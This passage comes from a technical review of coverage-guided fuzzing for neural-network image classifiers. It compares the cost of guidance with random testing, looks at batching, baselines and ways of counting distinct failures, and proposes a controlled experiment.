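$$\frac{f_g}{f_r}>\frac{c_g}{c_r}$$

In DeepHunter's LeNet-4 experiment, search guided by NC found 2,096 errors, 5.4 times as many as the 390 found by random testing. Guided search would still find more errors in equal time if a guided iteration took less than 5.4 times as long as an unguided one. Xie and colleagues report an average of 0.24 seconds per iteration but give no separate figure for random testing. If a guided iteration took 0.24 seconds, an unguided one would have to take about 0.045 seconds or less for random testing to find as many errors in the same time. That seems unlikely, because NC only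 has to update 148 entries on this network. KMNC's advantage at equal time is less certain, because it found only 2.9 times as many errors as random testing and has to update 1,000 entries per neuron if each range has 1,000 sections.

Ratios of running time can be much larger than these. In Vekariya and colleagues' FuzzInsight experiments on CIFAR-100, a run guided by NC took 19 times as long as one guided by LSCD, and a run guided by KMNC took 74 times as long. A run of the same fuzzer with no coverage should take no longer than the LSCD run. If DeepHunter's ratios of failures found, 5.4 for NC and 2.9 for KMNC, held there too, random search would find at least 3.5 times as many failures as NC in the same time, and over 25 times as many as KMNC. This is only an illustration, because the ratios come from different networks and code. But every FuzzInsight run had 15,000 iterations, and LSCD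 could have done about 1.1 million in the time KMNC took.

Much of the extra computation for guidance can come from the way the code is written, as in the fuzzer in Huawei's MindArmour library. It measures the coverage of the first of a seed's 20 mutants, then of the first two together, and so on up to all 20. Each measurement runs the images through the network again instead of reusing saved activations, so the network processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 images for coverage and another 20 for the predictions. Without coverage, it would process only the 20. Guidance therefore requires processing 11.5 times as many images, and it would have to find more than 11.5 times as many failures per mutant to be worth using. Updating a running record of coverage would remove nearly all of this extra work. The fuzzer also has no option to turn coverage off, so a user can't measure the difference without editing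 the code.

Guidance is easiest to justify when each test is already slow without it. If a driving simulator takes ten seconds per test, a quarter of a second spent on coverage adds only 2.5% to the time, so even a slight improvement in the search would make up for it.

The ratio of failure rates also depends on which failures the tester wants. Random search found no planted NaN in a million samples, so its failure rate was probably below 3 in a million. Even a very slow guided search could beat that if the baseline was fair.

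### How slow a perfect method can be

Böhme and Paul (2016) studied the same trade-off for ordinary programs, asking how long the most effective systematic method could spend on each test before random testing overtook it. *STADS* (2018) describes their work as the first probabilistic analysis of the efficiency of automated testing.

Their model divides all possible inputs into $k$ groups such that either every input in a group fails or none does. The ideal method tests exactly one input from each group, in random order, and takes $c$ units of time per test. Random testing draws inputs independently, so it often repeats a group, but each test takes only one unit. The goal is to establish that the program works on a share $x$ of its inputs.

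One test settles a whole group, so the ideal method settles a share $n/k$ of the inputs on average with $n$ tests, and it reaches $x$ in time $cxk$. Under random testing, a group that contains a share $p_i$ of the inputs is still untested after $n$ tests with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected share still unsettled is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(1-p_i)^n\le\frac{k}{en}$$

because no term can exceed $1/(en)$, whatever the size of the group. Random testing therefore reaches $x$ after at most $k/(e(1-x))$ tests, and the ideal method can be faster only if

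$$c<\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}$$

For $x$ = 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so a perfect method that takes five times as long per test loses to random testing. For 99%, the limit is about 37. These limits are generous to the perfect method, since if all the groups are the same size, random testing catches up at about 2.6 for 90%.

The bound no longer depends on the number of groups, so a larger program doesn't allow the systematic method any more time per test. But analysing a larger program usually takes longer. This is probably why *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020), which summarises the analysis, says random testing becomes more efficient once a program passes a certain size. It isn't clear that the same holds for networks. A larger network has more neurons to track, but each forward pass also takes longer, so tracking could take up the same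 share of the time per test, or even a smaller one.

Most of the model's assumptions favor coverage guidance. No known coverage measure sorts images into groups whose members all fail or all pass, and a real fuzzer tests many near copies of the same image. A limit of 4.1 is therefore probably too lenient for a coverage-guided fuzzer used to build confidence in the network.

The goal itself works against guidance, though. In the "bad!" program, about 99.6% of inputs fail the check on the first character, so a single random input will probably settle almost everything, yet the crash remains unfound. A tester who is looking for rare failures needs a different measure. *STADS* gives the expected number of groups, out of $S$, in which $n$ random tests reveal an error:

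$$g(n)=S-\sum_{i=1}^{S}(1-p_i\theta_i)^n$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the chance that an input in group $i$ reveals an error, and it can be less than 1, which suits networks better. If $p_i\theta_i$ is one in a million for some group, random search has a 1% chance of finding that group's error in 10,000 tests. If guidance raises the rate to one in 10,000 but makes each test ten times as slow, the guided search runs only 1,000 tests in the same time but has a nearly 10% chance of finding the error. For an error with a rate of 5%, both searches succeed almost immediately, so guidance gains nothing.

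### Batching

Changing a fuzzer's code can alter its output more than changing its coverage criterion. In June 2026, Zhang and Sui compared a fuzzer that handles one mutant at a time with one that mutates, runs and checks a batch at once on a graphics processor. Each task, which they call a specification, is one image with its permitted pixel ranges. The sequential version spent 60 seconds on each specification, while the batched version spent 60 seconds on all of a network's 14 to 199 specifications at once.

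The table gives the results for the batched version that sets a separate step size for each pixel. A version with one step size for all pixels did nearly as well.

| Test set | Mutants per second, sequential / batched | Violations, sequential / batched | NC, sequential / batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 / 417.9 | 19,229 / 75,208 | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 / 524.0 | 14,562 / 61,527 | 57.2% / 64.1% |
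| TinyImageNet | 10.9 / 430.7 | 16,890 / 25,274 | 59.0% / 70.0% |

Throughput rose by up to 40 times. The number of violations rose about fourfold on two test sets and by half on TinyImageNet. On traffic signs, every method reached 100% NC, but the violation counts differed fourfold, so final coverage did not indicate how many failures a method had found.

Zhang and Sui's own figures cast doubt on their view that the extra violations come mainly from higher throughput. On CIFAR-100, the sequential version ran for 199 minutes in total and the batched version for two. At the reported speeds, that is about 181,000 mutants against 63,000. The sequential version tried nearly three times as many mutants but found a quarter as many violations. About 8% of its mutants failed, compared with 98% for the batched version. Batching explains why the failures came faster, but not why there were more of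 them. One possible reason is step size. The sequential version uses a fixed step of 0.01, while the batched version scales its steps to the permitted range and takes larger ones as it reuses a seed.

A second comparison, at fixed times, also casts doubt on the traffic sign result. It implies that the sequential version had found about 40,600 violations after an hour, more than twice the total in the table, which would reduce the gap to less than twofold. On all three test sets, the sequential version records its first violation just after 60 seconds, when its time on the first specification runs out. It may have logged its results only at the end of each specification, in which case the reported delay doesn't show how long the search took.

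When 98% of mutants fail, counting failures is almost the same as counting mutants. The fuzzer raises the failure rate by giving violations a weight of 100 and new coverage a weight of 10 when it chooses seeds, so it mostly mutates images that already fail. On average, half of its mutations also follow the gradient of the loss. The results show that a fair comparison has to batch every method equally well, but not whether coverage feedback contributed anything, because every version in the study kept it on. Random search should be the easiest method to batch, since it has no coverage record to update.

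### What the random baselines could do

A guided fuzzer has another advantage over one-step random search that doesn't come from its coverage signal. It mutates its own mutants, so it can move further from the original image.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network's score for the right class leads the next-highest score by 4, and each mutation changes that lead by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network misclassifies the image when the lead drops below zero.

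| Search | Average network runs per failure |
|---|---|
| One mutation of the original each time | about 32,000 |
| Chains of 16 mutations, with no feedback | about 100 |
| Chains that keep only mutations that narrow the lead | about 12 |

The middle search uses no information. After 16 mutations, the total change has a standard deviation of 4, so about 16% of chains end in a failure. Almost any method that builds chains would look very good compared with the one-step search, so a fair test of coverage guidance is whether it beats the middle search's 100. In a real comparison, the chained images would also have changed more, so all the searches need the same limit on the total change.

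Even applying the same limit to both searches can favour the guided one if the baseline cannot reach that limit. In the quantization experiment, Odena and Goodfellow let each pixel move by up to 0.4. If each mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single mutation would almost never move a pixel that far, while a chain of 64 would do so routinely.

The published descriptions don't specify which kind of random search these studies used. Odena and Goodfellow describe the NaN baseline as 100,000 "samples from the corpus", without saying whether they added the mutants to that corpus. If they didn't, TensorFuzz's ten successes against the baseline's none might show that accumulating noise helps, while providing little evidence about coverage.

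DeepHunter has a random testing mode, which Xie and colleagues describe only as running without coverage guidance. In this mode, a fuzzer could discard every mutant, which would make it a one-step search, or keep every mutant that passes, which would give it long chains but a huge corpus. The ratio of 5.4 could come entirely from chaining if the random mode was a one-step search, but if it built chains too, the ratio would be evidence for coverage, apart from the possible effects of the seed rule.

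One of DeepHunter's failures suggests that chaining mutations was important. When Xie and colleagues used NC to guide the search on ResNet-20 in their 2018 experiments, NC stopped rising, so the fuzzer kept no new mutants. It became a random search limited to mutants one step away from the batches it already had, and it found no errors. Keeping a few mutants at random would have let it go further, and the experiment can't show whether selecting them by coverage would have worked better.

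Some later studies did use chained baselines, and guidance looks less impressive in them once computation is taken into account. CoCoFuzzing's guided search did twice as much damage to CODE2SEQ per test but took about ten times as many runs of the model. In Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, NLC found 1.4 times as many failures as the top-k pattern criterion, which behaved like chained random search under the same pixel limit. Given equal time, NLC would lose that lead if each mutant it kept took more than 1.4 times as long to find as each one kept by the top-k criterion.

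### Standards from ordinary fuzzing

Evaluations of fuzzers for ordinary programs have had similar problems. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers and found problems in every one. They recommend a clear baseline, repeated runs with a statistical test, a range of target programs, a careful account of the starting inputs, and runs of at least 24 hours. They also recommend counting known bugs rather than crashes where possible, because one bug can cause many crashes.

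Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, found that coverage and bugs found are strongly correlated in ordinary programs, but the fuzzer that reaches the most coverage may not find the most bugs. The same caution applies to neural networks, where the link between coverage and failures is weaker and several studies still compare fuzzers mainly by coverage.

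Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still neglected statistical tests despite these published standards. They also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers and found problems with several of the original claims.

The number of repeated runs limits how small a p-value a rank test can give. Zhang and Sui ran each batch size five times and compared the results with such a test. With five runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. They had up to 45 comparisons to make, and no result could have been significant under the strict correction they first considered. They switched to a more lenient correction. Ten runs on each side would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to about 0.00001.

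### An experiment that could decide

The disagreement about cost could be settled by an experiment with five arms:

| Arm | How it changes an image | What it keeps for further mutation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step random | Random mutation of an original image | Nothing |
| Chained random | Random mutation of any seed | Passing mutants chosen by lot |
| Coverage-guided | Random mutation of any seed | Passing mutants that raise coverage |
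| Loss-guided | Random mutation of any seed | Passing mutants with a higher loss than their parent |
| Gradient | Projected gradient descent from a random start | Nothing |

The chained random arm needs the most care. It should keep passing mutants at the same rate as the coverage-guided arm. If it kept all of them, its corpus would grow much faster, and the two searches would differ in more than the coverage signal. An experimenter could record what share of each thousand passing mutants the guided arm keeps, then have the random arm keep the same share, chosen at random. The random arm will get through more mutants in the same time, so it would continue at the last recorded rate once it passes the end of the guided arm's record.

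All the arms should start from the same images and limit the total change from the original image, not from the latest parent. The three arms that keep mutants should share a rule for choosing seeds, because in DeepHunter's results that rule alone changed the number of errors found by a factor of three. The main comparison should use only changes to pixel values, so that the gradient arm can reach the same images as the others. A further round could add rotations and shifts for the other four arms.

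Every method should run for the same time on the same machine, with efficient batched code and equal tuning effort. The experimenter should record failures throughout the run, because random search may lead early and fall behind once it has found the easy failures. The experimenter should also count near copies of the same mistake as one failure.

The coverage-guided arm should run with at least two coverage criteria. If NC is full from the start, neither the guided arm nor its matched control will keep any inputs, and the comparison will show only that NC was saturated. Coverage would have a better chance of helping with TensorFuzz's distance or NLC. The targets should include both ordinary misclassifications and rare failures, such as disagreements between a network and its quantized copy, because the theoretical case for guidance is strongest for rare failures.

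If chained random search beats one-step random search and coverage guidance does no better than chained random search, then the earlier successes probably came from chaining. If coverage guidance finds more failures per mutant but fewer per second, the signal is useful but takes too long to compute, and faster code could change the result. If coverage guidance leads only on rare failures, that would support Odena and Goodfellow's original argument but not the use of coverage to collect ordinary misclassifications. The loss-guided and coverage-guided arms differ only in which mutants they keep, so any gap between them would come from the signal and the time needed to compute it.

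Ten repeats of each arm would be more than enough to allow a strict statistical correction for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five arms. If each run took as long as DeepHunter's did on LeNet-4, ten repeats of all five arms with one coverage criterion would take less than seven hours on one machine.

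## Whether guided fuzzers find different failures

Coverage guidance could be worth using even if it finds no more failures than random search, provided it finds different ones. Pei and colleagues defended DeepXplore's coverage term for this reason, although the term reduced the number of disagreements found. To test the claim, researchers have to decide when two failing images reveal the same fault in a network, and they have no agreed way to do this.

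A raw count of failures doesn't show how varied they are. In an invented example, fuzzer A produces 2,000 failing images from 35 starting images, and fuzzer B produces 400 from 200 starting images. A has five times as many failures, but they average 57 per starting image, and many may differ only by a little noise. A developer who looked at one failure per starting image would see 35 cases from A and 200 from B. Real results can be even more concentrated. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, all the failures from DLFuzz's default rule came from a single image.

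B may not have found more faults, though. If its 200 starting images are all narrow 4s that the network reads as 9s, they may reveal only one weakness, while A's 35 could include every digit.

### Ways to count distinct failures

The simplest method is to count the starting images that led to at least one failure, as Vekariya and colleagues did when they compared seed rules. They point out that earlier fuzzing studies rarely report even this number. The method assumes that all failures from one image have the same cause and that failures from different images have different causes. Both assumptions can be wrong, and the count can't exceed the number of starting images.

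Another option is to count pairs of true and predicted class, so that every 4 misread as a 9 counts as the same failure. A ten-class task has only 90 such pairs. A long run may find most of them, and the count is then no use for distinguishing a good fuzzer from a mediocre one. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 pairs, but some will differ only because two dog breeds have separate labels. The evenness score that Harel-Canada and colleagues used is coarser still, because it ignores the true class.

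Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, group failures by what the images look like. They run each misclassified image through VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, to get 512 numbers that describe the image's content. They add the true and predicted classes, compress the result to fewer dimensions and apply HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense group of points as a cluster and sets isolated points aside as noise. Each cluster counts as one fault. About 9,300 MNIST images that LeNet-5 misclassified formed 85 clusters.

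Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether a cluster behaves like a single fault. For each of the ten largest clusters on two CIFAR-10 networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. Accuracy on those held-out images rose from zero to an average of 67% on one network and 69% on the other. On images from the other clusters, it reached only 28% and 30%. The images in a cluster seem to have something in common, but it may be little more than their true class, since retraining on misclassified cats could simply make the network more likely to predict "cat".

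Clustering can bias the fault count when the images are fuzzed. Fifty-seven near copies of one picture form a dense group, so HDBSCAN would probably count them as a cluster. It could label two failures from a starting image unlike any other as noise, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues discard. In the invented example, the method could count 35 faults for A but far fewer than 200 for B, whose failures come from 200 starting images. Keeping only one failure for each combination of starting image and wrong class before clustering would remove most of this bias.

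A feature map groups inputs by properties that people can name, instead of by cluster. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) places each handwritten digit on a grid according to two properties, such as stroke thickness and tilt, and counts the cells that contain at least one failure. To choose the properties, three of the researchers labelled 630 digits by eye and looked for formulas that matched their judgements. The correlation was 0.90 for breaks in the stroke, 0.67 for thickness and 0.43 for tilt. They dropped smoothness, where the correlation was only 0.05.

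This method assumes that the chosen properties matter to the network and that failures in different cells are distinct. A digit that gradually thickens can pass through several cells while failing for the same reason in each. The maps suggest that this happens, because thin, left-leaning digits failed across a whole region.

### DeepHyperion and DLFuzz

DeepHyperion also generates tests. It keeps a map with one digit per cell, picks a filled cell at random and slightly moves the control points of the curves that make up its digit. It adds the new digit to the map if the new digit's cell is empty, or replaces the digit already there if the new one is closer to being misclassified, judging by the network's confidence. This is a form of coverage guidance, but it covers visible properties of the input instead of neurons.

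Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DLFuzz and with DeepJanus, which also changes digits by moving their curves. They ran each tool 30 times for an hour at a time, starting from 900 images of the digit 5.

| Tool | Average failures per run |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, tilt and thickness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, breaks and thickness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, tilt and breaks | 1,163 |
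| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells on every map, significantly more than either of the other tools. On the map of tilt and thickness, it found failures in over 250 more cells than the next-best tool.

The cell count depends more on the raw count than it appears to. DLFuzz found 111 failures per run, so it could fill at most about 111 cells. A DeepHyperion map has at most 25 × 25 = 625 cells, so by its own measure over 90% of its 7,292 failures were repeats, landing in a cell that already had one. DeepHyperion's failures were also more spread out than DLFuzz's, but only slightly on the map of breaks and thickness, despite being 24 times as numerous.

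The measure favours DeepHyperion in two ways. DeepHyperion, unlike DLFuzz, was designed to fill these maps. The tilt formula also uses every pixel that isn't completely black, and DLFuzz often adds faint noise to the background, which could give differently tilted digits similar tilt values. This might explain part of the large gap on the map of tilt and thickness.

The experiment is good evidence that a search aimed at visible differences can find many visibly different failures. It had no random-search baseline, so it can't show whether neuron coverage helps DLFuzz find more varied failures than random search would.

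### Whether coverage tracks distinct faults

If coverage is a good guide to distinct faults, test sets with higher coverage should reveal more of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on six combinations of network and dataset. For each, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They correlated the number of fault clusters in each set with its scores on seven coverage criteria and two diversity measures.

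One of the diversity measures, geometric diversity, uses the VGG-16 descriptions of the images. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the descriptions of the images in a set $S$,

$$G(S)=\det(VV^\top)$$

The score is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two descriptions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, so two unrelated images at right angles score 1 and two near copies 5 degrees apart score 0.008. An exact duplicate reduces the whole set's score to zero, so the measure penalizes the repetition that inflates raw counts.

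The table shows how many of the 30 settings had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the descriptions | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0 |

The seven coverage criteria succeeded in 18 of 210 settings. Chance would produce about five, so there may be a weak link, but it is too unreliable to guide a search. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images misclassified. Diversity showed an advantage only when Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted clusters, so the conclusion depended on what they counted.

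Geometric diversity is not a strong predictor either. On MNIST its correlations with faults ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in rank. It also had an advantage over coverage, which is computed from the network under test. The diversity score and the fault clusters are both based on the same VGG-16 descriptions, so a set that spreads widely through that space is likely to touch more clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and found that sets touching more of these clusters did not contain more faults. This result is reassuring, but the diversity score and the fault clusters still share the same descriptions.

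The test sets contained only natural images. Coverage might be more informative in a fuzzer, which compares a mutant with its parent or its corpus. The results still weaken the case that more coverage means more kinds of failure, and they suggest trying a fuzzer that keeps mutants for their geometric diversity.

### When a new kind of failure is an invalid image

An image that no longer shows a digit can distort a count of distinct failures more than a count of all failures. It adds only one to the total, but it may fall in an otherwise empty cell of a feature map and be counted as a new kind of failure. Coverage guidance could make this worse, because images outside the task's normal range may produce the unusual activations that coverage criteria reward.

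Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked whether generated tests were valid with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reproduce its training images and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. They counted a test as invalid if the autoencoder reproduced it too poorly. They checked tests that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic (which combines concrete runs with symbolic analysis) generated for eight classifiers of digit images. All three tools were set to increase neuron coverage (NC).

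On average, 42% of the tests were invalid, including every DeepConcolic test. DLFuzz's rate was 36 to 46% on three of the four MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9 to 20% on SVHN. DeepXplore's rate depended on how it changed the image: on MNIST, over 90% of its tests were invalid when it covered part of the image with a patch, but under 1% were when it added small squares.

Dola and colleagues also report that invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure overstates the problem because a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so its invalid ones matched or beat them automatically. Invalid tests did at least as well in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, and five of those 11 were ties at zero. The valid and invalid sets also differed in size, and a larger set usually covers more.

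Comparing sets of equal size on LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, is more informative. The first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69% of the neurons, and the first 100 invalid ones covered 67%. Together they covered 81%, or six neurons more than the valid tests alone. Another 100 valid tests might also have covered some of those six. With DLFuzz, the invalid tests covered no neurons that the valid tests had missed.

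The evidence is clearer for NBC and SNAC, the criteria for activations outside the training range. On the four MNIST networks, DeepXplore's valid tests reached at most 0.2% NBC and 0.4% SNAC, while its invalid tests reached 1.8 to 3.4% NBC and 1.9 to 6.8% SNAC. A fuzzer that followed either criterion on these networks would have gained very little coverage from images that the validator accepted.

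But these rates depend on the validator. When Dola and colleagues switched to PixelCNN++, another generative model, it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests and over 60% of its SVHN tests. People were much more lenient. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images from five generators, two people per image. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of images that people recognised as belonging to the task. The second is the percentage of those that kept their original label. Both exclude images on which the two people disagreed about validity or label.

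| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

DLFuzz and DeepXplore both use neuron coverage (NC) to guide their search. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations instead alter the internal representation of an image-generating model, so they can turn one clean digit into another. On SVHN, 90% of Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so most of its apparent failures were not mistakes by the classifier.

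DLFuzz scored highest on validity, although the validator from Dola's study accepted only 37% of the same MNIST images. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to DLFuzz often leaving the background slightly grey, whereas MNIST backgrounds are black. The grey can make the validator classify an image as invalid even though a person can still recognise the digit. So coverage guidance can produce meaningful images, at least when the tool makes only faint changes. DLFuzz's 50% label preservation on SVHN is harder to explain, since faint noise shouldn't often turn one digit into another. Some of the small, blurry originals may already have been hard to read.

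The samples were small, with 100 images per tool for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. All the digit images were generated from 5s, and all the ImageNet images from pizzas. Neither study ran a tool with its coverage term switched off, so the differences between tools may come from how they change images rather than from their guidance. A fair comparison of distinct failures should remove invalid and relabelled images before counting. DeepHunter's limits on pixel changes exclude some of these images, but people should also check a sample of each method's failures.

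### How far the failures overlap

To show that guided fuzzers find different failures, an experimenter would count the kinds of failure found only by guided search, only by random search, only by a gradient method, and by more than one of these methods. Published studies of neural network fuzzers rarely, if ever, report these counts.

The closest evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that training against gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and concluded that coverage-driven and gradient-based methods "uncover different defects". But repairing one fault may not repair another, even when the two are related. The study also did not test random search with DeepHunter's mutations, and such a search might have found the same failures without coverage guidance.

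A direct count would be fairly easy to add to the five-arm experiment in the previous section. The experimenter would pool the valid failures from all the arms, cluster them and record which arms contributed to each cluster. Clustering each arm's failures separately would not work, because the clusters from one arm would not correspond to those from another.

The count also needs a baseline, since two runs of the same random search won't find exactly the same failures. Suppose two random runs each find 80 kinds of failure and share 65 of them. The second run then adds 15 kinds to the first. Guided runs would have to add clearly more than 15, over repeated runs, to support the claim that guidance reaches failures that random search misses.

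### Estimating what each search has yet to find

A method that has found fewer kinds of failure so far may still be able to find more kinds overall. *STADS* addresses the same problem for ordinary fuzzers by borrowing from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest never sees every species, but can use the number of species caught only once or twice to estimate how many remain. The survey is probably nearly complete if most species have turned up many times, but it has likely missed some if many have turned up only once.

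For a neural network fuzzer, each mutant is like a caught insect and each kind of failure is a species. Let $S$ be the number of kinds found in $n$ mutants, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. A standard estimate of the kinds still missing, known as Chao1, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mutant reveals a new kind are

$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},\qquad \hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

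If the search runs for as long again, the expected total is approximately

$$S+\hat f_0\left(1-e^{-f_1/\hat f_0}\right)$$

The table applies these formulas to invented results from one hour each of random and guided search. The guided search tries fewer mutants because measuring coverage takes time.

| | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants tried, $n$ | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Kinds of failure found, $S$ | 60 | 50 |
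| Kinds seen once, $f_1$ | 12 | 30 |
| Kinds seen twice, $f_2$ | 9 | 10 |
| Estimated kinds still missing, $\hat f_0$ | 8 | 45 |
| Chance that the next mutant reveals a new kind, $\hat U$ | 0.024% | 0.15% |
| Expected total after a second hour | 66 | 72 |

After an hour, random search is ahead by 60 kinds of failure to 50, but it has few new kinds left to find. The guided search has an estimated 45 left and would probably take the lead in the second hour. Comparing only the one-hour counts would miss this. If the figures for $f_1$ were reversed, a longer run would only widen random search's lead.

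The same approach can help when a search finds no failures, as with the random searches for a NaN, but the experimenter has to sort the passing mutants into kinds of behaviour too. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good-Turing estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that a generated input exposes an error. If 40 kinds of behaviour appeared only once in 100,000 mutants, the estimated bound is 40/100,000, or 0.04% per mutant. There could still be an error that occurs once in a million tries.

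These estimates assume that each mutant is an independent draw, but a guided fuzzer uses earlier results to choose what to mutate next. *STADS* tested the approach on AFL, which also violates this assumption, using six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved with longer runs.

The method may be less reliable for neural network fuzzers, because they can produce so many near copies. If a fuzzer returns to every promising seed dozens of times, it will rarely see any kind of failure only once. Then $f_1$ is close to zero and the formula suggests that almost no kinds are missing, even if the fuzzer has worked on only 35 of its starting images. One remedy is to treat each starting image and all its descendants as a single sample, so that a kind of failure counts as seen once if it came from only one starting image. This makes the samples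 closer to independent, although a guided fuzzer still mutates some starting images more than others.

Each estimate also covers only failures that the method can reach. A gradient attack that changes pixels by tiny amounts could find every kind of failure it can produce without ever finding one that requires a rotation. In the table, the estimated totals are 68 kinds for random search and 95 for guided search, but the formulas don't show whether the 68 are among the 95. Finding out would still require clustering both sets of failures together.
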